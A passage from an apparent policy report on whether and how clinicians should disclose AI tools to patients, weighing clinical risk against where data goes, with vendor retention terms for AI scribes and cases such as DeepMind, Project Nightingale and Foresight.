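They are just as critical of what they call "front-door consent", the stack of forms that patients must sign before a clinic will see them. Patients rarely read or understand these forms, and those who refuse to sign cannot get care at that clinic. A line about AI in these forms would protect the clinic without informing patients.

Pruski (2024), writing about Britain's National Health Service in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, agrees that hospitals must not use consent to avoid liability for substandard care. He would rather rely on regulators and formal evaluation, partly because most patients lack the technical knowledge to examine an AI system for faults.

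The charge is persuasive about bad tools but weaker as a prediction of what disclosure would do, since none of these authors describes a hospital that escaped blame because it had told patients about AI. Patients who consent to surgery do not give up the right to sue over a botched operation, and courts could treat AI the same way. Silence can also protect hospitals, because a patient who has never heard of the scribe company is unlikely to trace a leak to it. *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* (Ellertson and Sharp, 2025), an editorial in the same journal issue, warns that patients may read secrecy as disrespectful or self-interested.

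Even if the hospital should never have bought a poor tool, that doesn't help a patient whose doctor is already using it. Hatherley could say that the doctor should stop using it. Sometimes she can, but with something like the sepsis alert she usually can't, and then a warning may be all she can offer.

The man's HIV score resembles the sepsis alert, because the hospital has built it into the record and it appears for every patient it covers. The scribe resembles the chatbot, because his doctor can turn it off for one visit without affecting anyone else, and people differ in how much they mind a recording. Someone could therefore accept everything Spector-Bagdady and London say and still think patients should have a choice about the scribe.

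### Extending the argument to privacy

Hatherley discusses risk in terms of safety and does not ask whether a doctor should tell patients that a tool sends their records to a company. An opponent of such a duty could extend his reasoning to that question.

Extending the argument to privacy would start with what doctors already leave out. One company supplies the hospital's record system, another rents out the servers that store it, and an outside laboratory tests the blood. Doctors don't list these companies at the start of a visit, and few people think this wrongs their patients. Doctors also don't mention ransomware, which criminals use to lock a hospital's files and demand payment. Hatherley points out that such attacks have shut operating theatres and harmed patients, and that there are no calls for doctors to disclose the risk. He uses this to argue that the risk of tampering with AI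 is not worth disclosing, but the example applies at least as well to privacy, because intruders who can lock files can often copy them too. If silence is acceptable in all these cases, requiring doctors to name the company behind an AI scribe is a double standard.

Pruski gives the opponent some support. He thinks the main privacy problem is data security, which is poor in many European hospitals with or without AI. Record systems and online consultations already handle sensitive data every day. He concludes that AI raises no privacy issue that would put it in a new category for consent.

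The opponent would then apply Hatherley's advice about unsafe tools to unsafe data flows. The hospital can read its contract with the scribe company, test the company's encryption and check who on its staff can listen to recordings, but a patient cannot. If a data flow is too risky to keep quiet about, the hospital should stop it, tighten security, or insist that the company delete the audio. If it is safe enough to continue, it is no different from sending blood to the laboratory. The patient needs no warning in either case. A warning might even make things worse, because a hospital that has warned its patients has less reason to bargain for deletion.

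Anyone who thinks patients should be told about data flows has to answer this argument. One answer is that Hatherley's remedy suits errors better than exposure. A hospital can test a diagnostic system, find that it misreads scans of darker skin, and then fix or reject it, but a scribe that passes every accuracy test still sends the company the whole conversation. This shows that hospitals cannot remove the risk of exposure before they start using the tool. It doesn't show that the risk is special, because the laboratory also still receives the blood, however accurate its tests are.

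A better answer depends on what the recipient does with the information. A laboratory that tests blood and a cloud host that stores files are both working for the hospital, and patients could easily have guessed that some company does these jobs, though they may not know its name. But a company that keeps recordings to improve a product it sells to others is serving its own interests. Pruski accepts that an AI system's learning from patients changes the question of consent if the company uses the data commercially or for research.

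He makes an exception for a system that learns only within one hospital. He compares it to a doctor who gains experience, and its manufacturer to an agency that supplies temporary staff and benefits when they improve. The comparison works only if the data stays in the hospital. A temporary doctor leaves with memories and a duty of confidentiality, but not with a recording of every patient she has seen.

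Hatherley's restriction to locked systems does not solve this problem. Locking a system fixes its settings, but the company can still keep the records that pass through it and train the next version on them. A hospital could therefore supply the company with training data even while using a locked tool exactly as the regulator intended.

*Moore v. Regents* (1990) is a partial precedent in American law. A doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling him of plans to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that physicians must disclose personal research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their judgment. Cohen thinks the case has some use when a hospital adopts AI to save money, and Hatherley argued in his thesis that it strongly supports disclosure when clinicians have a financial stake in the company that made the tool.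 It applies only loosely to an AI scribe, because the interest in the recordings belongs to the company and doesn't affect treatment. It applies more closely if the hospital gets a discount in return for patients' recordings, because the hospital then also gains from their reuse.

The comparison with other vendors could also support more disclosure. If doctors have no good reason to treat the scribe company and the record company differently, they could end the inconsistency by telling patients more about both. Many patients may not know that an outside company stores their records, and doctors' silence about it hardly shows that patients don't care. But a full list of vendors would be useless for the reasons Cohen gives about excessive disclosure, and it would probably end up among the front-door forms.

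The double standard disappears if the duty doesn't depend on whether AI is involved. Doctors could have a duty to mention any recipient of patient information that gets much more than it needs for the patient's care or uses the information for its own purposes. Under that rule, they would mention a medical records company that sold patients' data, even if it used no AI. Opponents have a good case against a duty specific to AI, but a much weaker one against a duty to disclose surprising data flows.

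### When the patient asks

Pruski reaches nearly the same conclusion as Hatherley, but argues from British law. The *Montgomery* decision requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would find significant, or that the doctor knows or should know this particular patient would. If AI software adds no such risk and the doctor still makes the decision, Pruski sees no general need to mention it. Anaesthetists don't list every method of monitoring the heart during an operation, and doctors don't tell patients whether a machine or a person will analyse their blood. Patients trust the laboratory because it is accredited and its staff are licensed. Pruski expects people eventually to see AI in the same way, and he doubts that the NHS will always be able to offer care without it.

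For now, however, Pruski suggests that prudence may favour telling patients when AI has a substantial part in their diagnosis or treatment, because they do not yet expect it and may not think to ask. Some will object for reasons that have little to do with risk, such as a belief that AI will put people out of work. Pruski thinks that doctors must respect these decisions even if most people would find them strange.

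In his reply to Hatherley, *Materiality and practicality* (2024), Pruski again agrees that upfront disclosure should not be mandatory, but he finds problems in how Hatherley handles the argument from materiality. He also raises the possibility, which Hatherley leaves out, that in a democracy most people wanting doctors to disclose their use of AI might be reason enough to require it, even if the philosophical arguments against disclosure are sound. Hatherley's example of the gay doctor shows that this reasoning has limits, since a majority could demand information it has no right to. A disclosure rule for AI scribes would avoid that problem, because telling patients where their recordings go reveals nothing private about anyone else.

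Pruski holds that doctors must answer truthfully when patients ask whether AI is used in their care. Hatherley's thesis calls this a reactive duty, as opposed to a proactive duty to raise the subject, and treats it as relatively uncontroversial. Cohen, who mostly rejects legal liability for not disclosing AI use, thinks a doctor who falsely denied it might well have breached informed consent.

A reactive duty is much less demanding, but it helps only patients who know enough to ask, and Cohen thinks few do. A patient who assumes the phone on the desk is just a phone won't ask what it is for. The duty also requires some preparation. If the man asks whether the company keeps his recording, his doctor has to answer truthfully, which she can do only if she or the hospital has already found out.

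## The case for telling patients in proportion to the risk

Doctors would have to do little if their only duty were to answer patients' questions, but a duty to mention every use of AI would quickly become absurd. Ellertson and Sharp imagine a hospital that uses AI to choose its supplier of hand sanitizer, and doubt that every bottle needs a label disclosing this. Several writers therefore propose that hospitals decide tool by tool, keeping quiet about some, notifying patients about others and asking permission for a few. They agree that the decision should depend on risk but disagree about which risks count.

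### Two questions about each tool

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu published the best-known proposal in the medical journal JAMA in July 2025. They limit it to tools whose output a person reviews. Stanford Health Policy quotes them as explaining that hospitals rarely use autonomous AI.

Mello's slide presentation *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* reduces the proposal to two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, which depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how badly they could hurt someone. The second is whether the patient has a "meaningful opportunity to exercise agency", either by opting out or behaving differently in a way that serves their interests. According to Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary on the paper, a hospital should ask for consent when both the risk and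 the scope for agency are high, notify patients when only one of them is, and say nothing when neither is.

Because a person reviews the output, only the residual risk counts, meaning the harm likely to get past the reviewer. A tool that makes frequent mistakes might therefore need no disclosure if clinicians reliably catch them.

The question about agency explains why Mello and her colleagues would tell patients about some fairly harmless tools. They would tell a patient that AI drafted an email from the clinic, because the patient may then query a sentence that looks odd. They would also tell a daughter that AI summarised her mother's nursing notes, since she may log in, spot an omission and warn the next nurse.

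Mello and her colleagues don't recommend telling patients about every use of AI, although most Americans in a survey they cite wanted to hear about AI in their care. A hospital stay already gives patients more information than many can absorb, and disclosure can leave them worse off. In research they cite, patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated them significantly lower once they knew AI had drafted them. Where AI improves care, patients who refuse it may also get worse treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and her colleagues still want hospitals to be open as organisations about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, even when nobody mentions a tool at the bedside.

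Mello lists six things a hospital should tell patients when it discloses a tool: that it is using AI, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and any choice the patient has. The list doesn't include where the data goes, which doesn't affect the risk score either, since a leaked recording causes no physical harm. Under these criteria, privacy matters only indirectly, when a patient who dislikes being recorded has a chance to refuse.

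### Which risks count

Gerke's "proportionate transparency" uses a different measure. She told Medical Economics that the more AI influences a treatment decision, the greater the doctor's duty to explain it. That gives a doctor some reason to mention the man's HIV score, but almost none to mention a scribe, which she thinks plays no part in the doctor's decisions. Yet in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025) she urges clinicians to be open about scribes from the start, and to let patients who are uncomfortable with recording opt out easily without damaging their trust in the doctor. This is sensible advice, but the reason for it has to be the recording itself, not AI's influence on treatment.

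Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro published a similar scheme in 2024, with consent for some tools, notification for others and neither for the rest. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, reports that they consider how independently the tool acts, whether it would change the patient's care, how much clinical risk it adds, and how much work the consent process would create. A review, *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, also lists how much the patient interacts with the tool. The work of getting consent is a reason not to tell patients, while the other criteria measure reasons to tell them. That work is substantial when consent means a long discussion of how a model works, but small when it means asking whether the patient minds a recording.

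People don't want transparency strictly in proportion to risk either. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes an exercise with 29 people at Geneva University Hospitals, 24 of whom had used AI at work. They wanted more transparency as AI moved from informing patients to informing clinicians, and then to triage, diagnosis and treatment. They thought the risk was greatest at triage, but wanted more transparency about treatment. In scenarios where AI was more involved in care, data confidentiality was a top priority for them. The group was too small to represent patients in general, but its answers suggest that a scale based on clinical risk alone leaves out something people care about.

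*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review, recommends generally telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, and when their data will be used beyond ordinary care.

### The patient who gave way

In Gerke and Simon's full account, XY, the hypothetical patient who kept quiet about cannabis and mushrooms, had initially refused to let the scribe record the visit when filling in the clinic's forms at home. The clinic promises on the form that refusing will not interfere with the care XY would get in a normal visit. On the day, a medical assistant says that "most patients consent" and, when XY mentions the promise, cannot say how the visit will work without the scribe. The assistant asks the doctor, whom XY has never met, to explain. The doctor, who now relies on the tool for documentation, asks, "Is there something specific you're concerned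 about?" XY hesitates and then gives in.

On paper, this clinic met the strictest tier's requirements by asking for consent and offering a real choice. The choice failed in practice because XY could answer the doctor's question honestly only by bringing up the drug use at once, to a stranger, without knowing whether the recorder would stay off.

Gerke and Simon think the question was dismissive even if the doctor meant no pressure, because it left XY to challenge the doctor's authority. Patients may agree because they fear that the doctor will label them difficult. The pressure is worse for people who struggle with medical information, come from cultures that prize deference, or have insurance that gives them no other doctor to see. The case is invented, so it can show how a patient loses a choice that the form had guaranteed, but not how often this happens.

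In their view, care can be affected because the legal duty to explain an AI scribe is narrower than the ethical one. A doctor with no legal duty to explain a tool's risks has less reason to learn about them. She may then be unable to answer basic questions, and the patient may conclude that she is incompetent.

They suggest showing patients a short video about the scribe's benefits, its privacy and security risks, and what the hospital is doing about those risks. Assistants and doctors should then be available to answer questions. They also recommend that hospitals set up alternative ways of working and monitor them. Patients should be able to read the approved notes online, but hospitals should not make them feel responsible for catching errors.

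XY understood the scribe well enough to refuse it without the video. The alternative way of working would have helped most, because the doctor seems to have had no other plan for writing the note. Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, 13 of which dealt with scribes directly. Few specify who will write the notes if a patient refuses, or whether the appointment will change. Ontario's privacy commissioner does require that patients who refuse receive the "same or similar level of care", and a checklist from Saskatchewan's commissioner prompts clinics to check that staff are available to take notes by hand. Atiku concludes that a right to refuse means little unless somebody has the time to honour it.

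### Five tools, sorted twice

A hospital might run a sepsis score on its own computers and use a program on an outside company's servers to read scans before a radiologist checks them. It might also use an ambient scribe, and software that drafts replies to patients' portal messages for a clinician to edit. One of its doctors might type details of a case into a public, general-purpose chatbot to get ideas about a diagnosis.

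These five tools can be sorted by the criteria of Mello, Char and Xu, who put AI-drafted emails in the notification group. Mello's slides include a sample consent for an ambient scribe from the JAMA paper. The other three placements are inferences from the criteria.

The tools can also be sorted by who receives the data, whether it identifies the patient, whether the recipient may reuse it, and whether the patient can refuse without loss. This second sorting is original to this report. Under it, the hospital tells patients nothing if the data stays inside the hospital, or if a contractor receives only what it needs and uses it only for the hospital's work. The hospital notifies patients if the recipient gets much more data than it needs or may reuse it, and asks permission if the patient could also refuse without loss. Identifiable data should not go to a company that has no duty to keep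 it confidential.

| Tool | By Mello's criteria | By what happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| In-house sepsis score | Say nothing if nurses still check patients themselves; otherwise notify | Say nothing |
| Cloud image reader | Say nothing if a radiologist examines every scan | Say nothing if the company deletes the scans; notify or ask if it reuses them |
| Ambient scribe | Ask | Ask |
| Drafter of portal messages | Notify | Say nothing if the contract forbids reuse |
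| General chatbot | Say nothing | Don't enter identifiable details |

The sepsis score shows how much Mello's criteria depend on the human reviewer. Her slides describe a hypothetical tool called VitalSign, which scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a sepsis risk of at least 25 percent. One patient, Mr. Park, has unusual baseline readings because of his illnesses and recent surgery, so the tool sends no alert. He has severe sepsis by the time the nurse notices that he is getting worse, and he dies. A nurse can review and dismiss a false alarm, but a missed case gives her nothing to review. If nurses still screen patients themselves, the hospital can reasonably choose not to notify patients. If nurses have come to wait for the alert, the residual risk is high, and the hospital should notify patients even though they can't opt out.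 None of the data leaves the hospital, so the data questions give no further reason to notify them.

Whether the hospital should tell patients about the image reader depends on its contract with the company. A radiologist who examines every scan keeps the physical risk fairly low, and a patient can hardly opt out of part of the hospital's imaging system, so Mello's criteria weigh against telling patients. The answers to the data questions also weigh against it if the company deletes each scan after reading it, since patients would expect about the same of a laboratory. If the company may train on the scans, the hospital should tell patients. If it can also keep a patient's scans out of the training data without changing their care, it should ask the patient's permission to include them.

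Mello's criteria and the data questions agree on the scribe, but for different reasons. Mello's criteria call for consent only if mistakes in the note are a real physical danger, such as a wrong dose that the doctor overlooks. If scribes stopped making mistakes, those criteria would require only notification, but the data questions would still call for permission, because the company would still receive the whole conversation and the doctor could still type the note instead. Removing names would not settle the matter, because scribe companies may use de-identified data from a visit to improve their software without informing the patient, KFF Health News reports.

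For portal messages, privacy gives less reason to tell patients than Mello's criteria do. The patient has already sent the message through a system that an outside company may well run, so drafting a reply with AI adds little exposure if the contract forbids reuse of the data. The better reasons to tell patients are that they can watch for mistakes and that they think a person wrote the reply. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* warns that sending AI drafts under a clinician's own name could be a form of deception. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, UC San Diego Health labels such messages partly because patients might otherwise start to doubt that replies are authentic.

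The two ways of sorting differ most on the chatbot. Under Mello's criteria it resembles a textbook, since the doctor judges the answer and the patient has no practical way to opt out. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, a bioinformatician asked whether a doctor on call in the middle of the night should have to disclose looking something up. That is a fair point if the doctor types only "man in his thirties, sleeping badly". But if she pastes in his name, the date of the visit and his brother's drinking, a company with no contract with the hospital now holds his confidential information, and telling him would not fix that. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, say clinicians should not enter identifiable information into publicly available language models unless their institution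 has approved the system and made sure it protects the data.

Temsah and colleagues also clarify whether patients can refuse AI without loss by separating a patient's claim to keep their data out of a system from a claim to a parallel service without AI. They give the claim over data substantial weight, particularly where privacy is at stake, but a parallel service needs staff, time and equipment that the hospital may have good reason to use elsewhere. Refusing an AI scribe is mostly a claim over data, while refusing AI-equipped scanners is mostly a claim to a parallel service.

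The simplest way to combine the two sortings is to apply whichever is stricter. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, which draws on interviews with 20 members of hospital advisory councils, comes close to this. It proposes disclosure, assent or consent depending on the tool, with assent meaning that the patient agrees without a full discussion of risks and alternatives. A company's retention of data can by itself raise an otherwise low-risk tool to assent, however accurate the tool is. The paper puts scribes in the assent tier, partly because of the risk to private conversations.

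### Who does the grading

All of these schemes require someone to grade the tools, and hospitals may not know enough to do so. *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation in which only 8 percent of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. Little more than half had a formal process for approving AI before using it. The emergency physician Kenneth Iserson told Kusterbeck that clinicians generally don't know enough about AI to obtain informed consent for it.

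Individual doctors shouldn't be grading the risks. Mello advises each institution to set a notification policy for every tool, and to use its bargaining power as a buyer to get information from developers. That is harder for a small rural hospital than for Stanford. Questions about data are easier to answer, though. Finding out how often nurses miss a faulty sepsis score takes a study, but a hospital can usually find out whether a company may train on recordings by reading the contract. If the contract is unclear, that is useful to know before signing.

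*Consent All the Way Down* also raises a harder objection, that most tools will end up in the group patients aren't told about. Mello, Char and Xu keep a tool in that group when a human reviewer is likely to catch its errors, but they concede that overwork, unfamiliarity with the tool and automation bias (people's tendency to defer to machines) can undermine the review. A hospital that can't measure these problems will be tempted to assume that the review works, because not telling patients takes no effort. The commentary accepts that disclosure sometimes harms patients, but points out that the evidence comes from particular uses, such as messaging and reading mammograms, and doesn't justify silence about other uses.

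This objection seems right about the incentive, but hospitals could counter it by making notification the default and requiring a written reason for not telling patients. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* goes further and leaves no tools undisclosed, though for low-risk tools a notice on the hospital's website or in its general paperwork is enough.

But a general notice may inform nobody. Atiku reports that Australia's national safety commission allows clinics to disclose AI scribes through waiting-room posters, registration forms and booking information. *Consent All the Way Down* objects to such notices much as Nissenbaum objects to online privacy policies. It cites a 2008 calculation by Carnegie Mellon researchers that reading every privacy policy an average American encounters would take about 30 working days a year. The commentary would prefer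 competent intermediaries to judge AI tools on patients' behalf, but admits that healthcare does not yet have them.

This criticism is persuasive for most of the tools in the silent or notification groups. A patient learns almost nothing from a poster that says "we use AI", and *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls for a description of what the AI does in that patient's care. A website notice may still be worth having, because a journalist or patient group can read it and complain on everyone's behalf, but the hospital shouldn't count it as telling the man anything.

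The criticism is weaker when the patient has a simple choice to make at the time. Someone who can't evaluate an error rate can still decide whether to be recorded, and UCSF Health uses its scribe only with the patient's permission. Stanford University (2025) suggests questions for patients to ask about a scribe, similar to Kuhn's. A hospital that knows the answers can give them before recording starts, so patients don't have to know what to ask.

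## Where patient data goes when a clinic uses AI

Opponents of a duty to tell patients about AI use compare AI companies with the laboratories and cloud hosts that already handle patients' information. The comparison works only if AI tools send data along similar routes.

### Inside the hospital and on rented computers

The man's HIV score takes the shortest route, since nobody outside the hospital receives any data. But if the hospital adds this rather sensitive information to his record, it will go wherever the record goes, perhaps to a specialist, an insurer or a lawyer in a malpractice case.

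Many hospitals rent the servers that hold their records, so an AI tool "inside" the hospital may be running in another company's building. The tool's score doesn't change this arrangement, because that company already stores the patient record used to calculate it.

When a hospital uses a cloud-hosted model, its software sends a scan or part of a record to the company that runs the model, which sends back the model's answer. The hospital then needs to know what happens to the company's copy. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting out OpenAI's language models, may by default keep what customers send, and the answers, for up to 30 days to check for abuse, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Customers who want Microsoft to keep nothing have to apply for approval. Microsoft does not train its models on this material. Using such a service under a proper contract is quite like sending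 blood to a laboratory.

### What happens to a recorded visit

Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's ambient scribe, has a version for nurses. According to the *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, the nurse selects a patient on a phone and starts recording. If the Wi-Fi drops, the phone holds the recording and uploads it later. If the nurse forgets to stop, the recording runs for up to two hours, which on a busy ward could capture other people's conversations.

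Microsoft's computers turn the sound into text, pick out the medical details and draft entries for the nurse to correct. Microsoft also stores the recording, the transcript and the software's analysis of what people said. Only the entries the nurse files reach the patient's chart.

Microsoft keeps the audio and the transcript for up to 90 days. A few of its employees may open them to resolve a support request or to check accuracy while improving the models, which Microsoft trains only on anonymised data. Yet on the same page, Microsoft tells nurses who want to play back a recording that it does not retain audio after processing. Perhaps it means that nurses can't access the audio, but a nurse who read only that answer would wrongly tell patients that Microsoft doesn't keep it.

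Other companies keep less data. Suki, which sells AI scribes to solo doctors and large hospital groups, told the American Psychiatric Association (2025) that it stores audio and transcripts on Google's cloud servers for seven days. It said that only its operations team can open them, to regenerate a note, and that it removes identifying details before sending text to a language model. The association sent the same questions to 31 scribe companies. Some never answered, and it did not check the answers it received.

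Children's Primary Care Medical Group, which uses the American company Abridge, deletes audio and transcripts after 30 days, according to its *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*. The Australian company Heidi transcribes speech as people talk, "meaning no recordings are ever stored", according to its *UK patient explainer* (2025). In its *Privacy Policy*, Heidi also promises not to train its models on patient data. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that SimplePractice, whose office software 250,000 therapists use, deletes the audio of a therapy session once it has a transcript but may keep a de-identified copy of the transcript.

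| Scribe | Audio | Transcript | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Copilot, according to Microsoft | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Trains models on anonymised data |
| Suki, according to the American Psychiatric Association | 7 days | 7 days | Trains models on de-identified data |
| Abridge, at Children's Primary Care Medical Group | 30 days | 30 days | Research and development on de-identified data |
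| Heidi, according to Heidi | Not stored | As long as the clinician asks | No training on patient data |
| SimplePractice, according to ClearHealthCosts | Deleted after transcription | De-identified copy kept if the therapist's settings allow | Improves the instructions for drafting notes |

These time limits apply only to the identifiable versions, because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified copies.

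The wording on these pages is often looser than a patient would suppose. The children's clinics tell families that patient data is "used only to generate documentation for the visit", then say that research and development uses de-identified data. Both statements can be true only if de-identified records don't count as patient data. Lawyers use the term that way, but few parents would. Microsoft tells nurses that it trains on anonymised data, while one of its technical pages describes the data as "deidentified or pseudonymized". The difference matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymised data but generally does apply to pseudonymised data.

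### What the contract decides

These scribes differ mostly because of their contracts and settings. The speech recognition works much the same way whether the company deletes the recording after a week or after three months.

The most important contract term is the one on de-identification. A business associate may de-identify a hospital's records for its own purposes only if the contract allows it. Abridge's *Business Associate Agreement*, the standard contract on its website, permits using protected health information "for purposes of de-identification." A clinic can refuse such a term. Carlisle Medical's *Business Associate Agreement*, from a company that does not sell AI, forbids de-identification without the health provider's written consent.

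In June 2026 SimplePractice told therapists that it would keep de-identified transcripts from its AI note-taking service to improve its products. It excluded existing users unless they opted in, but included anyone who started using the service on or after June 16 unless they opted out. Therapists objected, and an advocacy group, the Psychotherapy Action Network, warned that corporations were likely to see patients' disclosures as "a monetizable asset". ClearHealthCosts asked whether this complied with HIPAA's requirement to use no more protected health information than necessary. SimplePractice replied that it used none, because it first removed all 18 identifiers on the Safe Harbor list and cut the link to client and therapist. It added that it never sells transcripts and that no AI system learns directly from them.

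That answers the legal question well, but it is less helpful to a therapist who thinks clients came for therapy, not to improve software. The therapist also makes the choice, and can set it for the whole practice, one client or a single session. SimplePractice supplies a guide and a sample consent form for clients, but clients see them only if the therapist passes them on.

Patient data may also go to a vendor's subcontractors. Altera, which sells hospital record systems, builds one of its AI products on software from Microsoft and a speech-recognition company, Soniox. Under Altera's *Sunrise Thread AI Specific Terms* (2025), the product sends protected health information to Microsoft, where it is governed by Microsoft's own business associate agreement, which Altera warns may divide the risks differently. The hospital accepts the other companies' terms by using the product, so the terms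 it negotiated with Altera may not apply to Microsoft's copy of the data. Abridge's agreement is more protective on this point because it requires the company to get reasonable assurances that its subcontractors will follow "substantially similar restrictions".

When a contract ends, Abridge must return or destroy protected health information that it no longer needs to run its business or meet legal duties. But in a later clause, both sides accept that returning or destroying it "will not be feasible" outside limited circumstances, and that Abridge will keep it under its terms with "Consumer Users", the people who use the apps it offers to the public. The clause seems to be written for patients with their own Abridge accounts, but its wording isn't limited to them, so a hospital's lawyer should ask about it.

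Companies leave it to clinicians to inform patients. Under Abridge's *Clinician Terms of Use Agreement*, updated in November 2025, the clinician "and not Abridge shall be solely responsible" for getting the patient's consent. In its terms for Dragon Copilot trials, Microsoft makes the customer solely responsible for notices and consents, and may ask for evidence of them. Abridge's *Privacy Policy* (2025) excludes the data that hospitals upload and refers patients to their provider's privacy notice. Patients also can't enforce the contract between Abridge and the clinic, because it gives no rights to anyone else.

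These are standard terms, and a large hospital can negotiate better ones. The American Psychiatric Association's *Patient Privacy and Security* warns doctors to read the terms of a business associate agreement, not just check that a company offers one. One agreement might let the company own the data, store it indefinitely and use it to develop AI, while another might give the company no ownership, prohibit training and require it to delete the data on request. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* also reports contracts that let companies train on identifiable patient data in ways HIPAA does not permit. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports that Britain's health service promotes scribes through a registry, set up in January 2026, on which suppliers certify their own compliance with data protection standards.

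### The chatbot on the doctor's phone

A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot sends them to a company that has no contract with the hospital. The American Psychiatric Association notes that such companies store users' chats and IP addresses, and that their terms may allow them to use the chats for training or advertising. The association calls entering patient information a HIPAA violation. The notes may travel over the same kind of connection, to the same kind of computer, as a query to a cloud-hosted model, but the company has made no promise to the hospital about how it will handle them.

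A hospital usually doesn't know when one of its doctors uses ChatGPT or a similar product. According to HealthLeaders, there are plenty of stories of executives discovering this, though it gives no figures. When Charlotte Blease and her colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in 2024, a fifth reported using generative AI in their clinical work, most often ChatGPT. That figure doesn't show how many typed in anything that could identify a patient.

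Deleting a chat may not erase the patient data in it. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the obligation lasted until that September. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and had nothing to do with medicine, but if a doctor had pasted a case history into one of those accounts and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

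### Four transfers in bulk

Hospitals have also handed over records by the million, for purposes that ranged from testing an app to training a model.

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed in 2015 to give identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury. The records went back five years and covered far more people than would ever have the condition. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was for their direct care. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law when it supplied the records for safety testing, partly because it had not told patients enough for them to expect this use. She required the trust to commit in writing to changing its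 practices but did not fine it, and the trust kept using the app.

A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people in the data. The Court of Appeal ended his case in December 2024 because a claim for the whole group could rely only on facts common to everyone in it, and those were not enough to support a claim for each person. Streams did not use machine learning. It applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results, so the best-known scandal about AI and patient data would have been just as bad if no AI company had been involved.

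The Wall Street Journal revealed in November 2019 that Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain in the United States, was moving the records of tens of millions of patients to Google's cloud under the name Project Nightingale. The data included names, dates of birth and diagnoses, and about 150 Google employees had access to much of it. Ascension had told neither its patients nor its doctors. It had signed a business associate agreement with Google, which was also building software to search the records and suggest changes to treatment. HHS opened an inquiry but has announced no violation. Ascension was probably within its rights, and the case is perhaps the clearest example of a lawful data flow that shocked the people it concerned.

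The University of Chicago gave Google several years of adult patients' records for research on predicting hospital patients' outcomes. Google's researchers reported in 2018 that they had trained models on 216,221 hospital stays at the university's hospital and another in San Francisco. The university had removed names but left in the dates of treatment, and its data also included doctors' free-text notes. In return for the records, the university received a permanent licence to use the resulting models for its own research.

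Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the Chicago hospital in 2015, sued both parties in 2019. He argued that the university had broken the privacy promises in its admission forms and had in effect sold his records. He also feared that Google could identify him by matching treatment dates with location data from his phone. A district judge dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020 because Dinerstein had not stated a valid claim. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the dismissal, but on the ground that he had no standing to sue in federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury, and a broken promise alone does not count as one. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had identified him or was trying to, and Google's contract forbade it to do so.

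So the appeals court never decided whether the university had wronged him. Its reasoning also puts patients in a difficult position, because a patient whose records Google had identified might well have standing, but Google would know about the identification long before the patient did.

In the fourth case, patient records stayed in a secure computing system that NHS England controls, rather than going to a technology company. In May 2025 researchers at University College London and King's College London announced Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's future diagnoses from past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. They were training it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. Some of the data came from general practices, which had supplied it during the pandemic for research on COVID-19. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association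 and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it about the project, and questioned whether the permission that practices had given covered training an AI model. NHS England paused the project.

Foresight gives little cause for objection if the only concern is who holds the data. The doctors, in whom patients had confided, objected to the purpose for which the data was used, which is the central concern of contextual integrity. Foresight may also be the most useful of the four projects to the public, which is one reason to ask for permission properly instead of stretching an old one.

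### How confidentiality fails after the transfer

Theft is the most visible danger. HHS's *Breach Portal* lists reported breaches that affect 500 or more people. Of 283 such reports in 2026 up to June 5, 246 involved hacking or similar attacks, according to Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026). Business associates, the companies that hospitals hire, were involved in 43 percent of large breaches in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 20 percent from 2009 to 2017, according to an analysis of the portal reported in Rosanes's *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (2026).

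HIPAA Journal (2026) counted at least 21.1 million people affected by health data breaches from January to May 2026, down from 33.1 million in the same months of 2025. It notes that hospitals and companies still investigating a breach often report 500 or 501 people as a placeholder, so the 2026 figure will probably rise.

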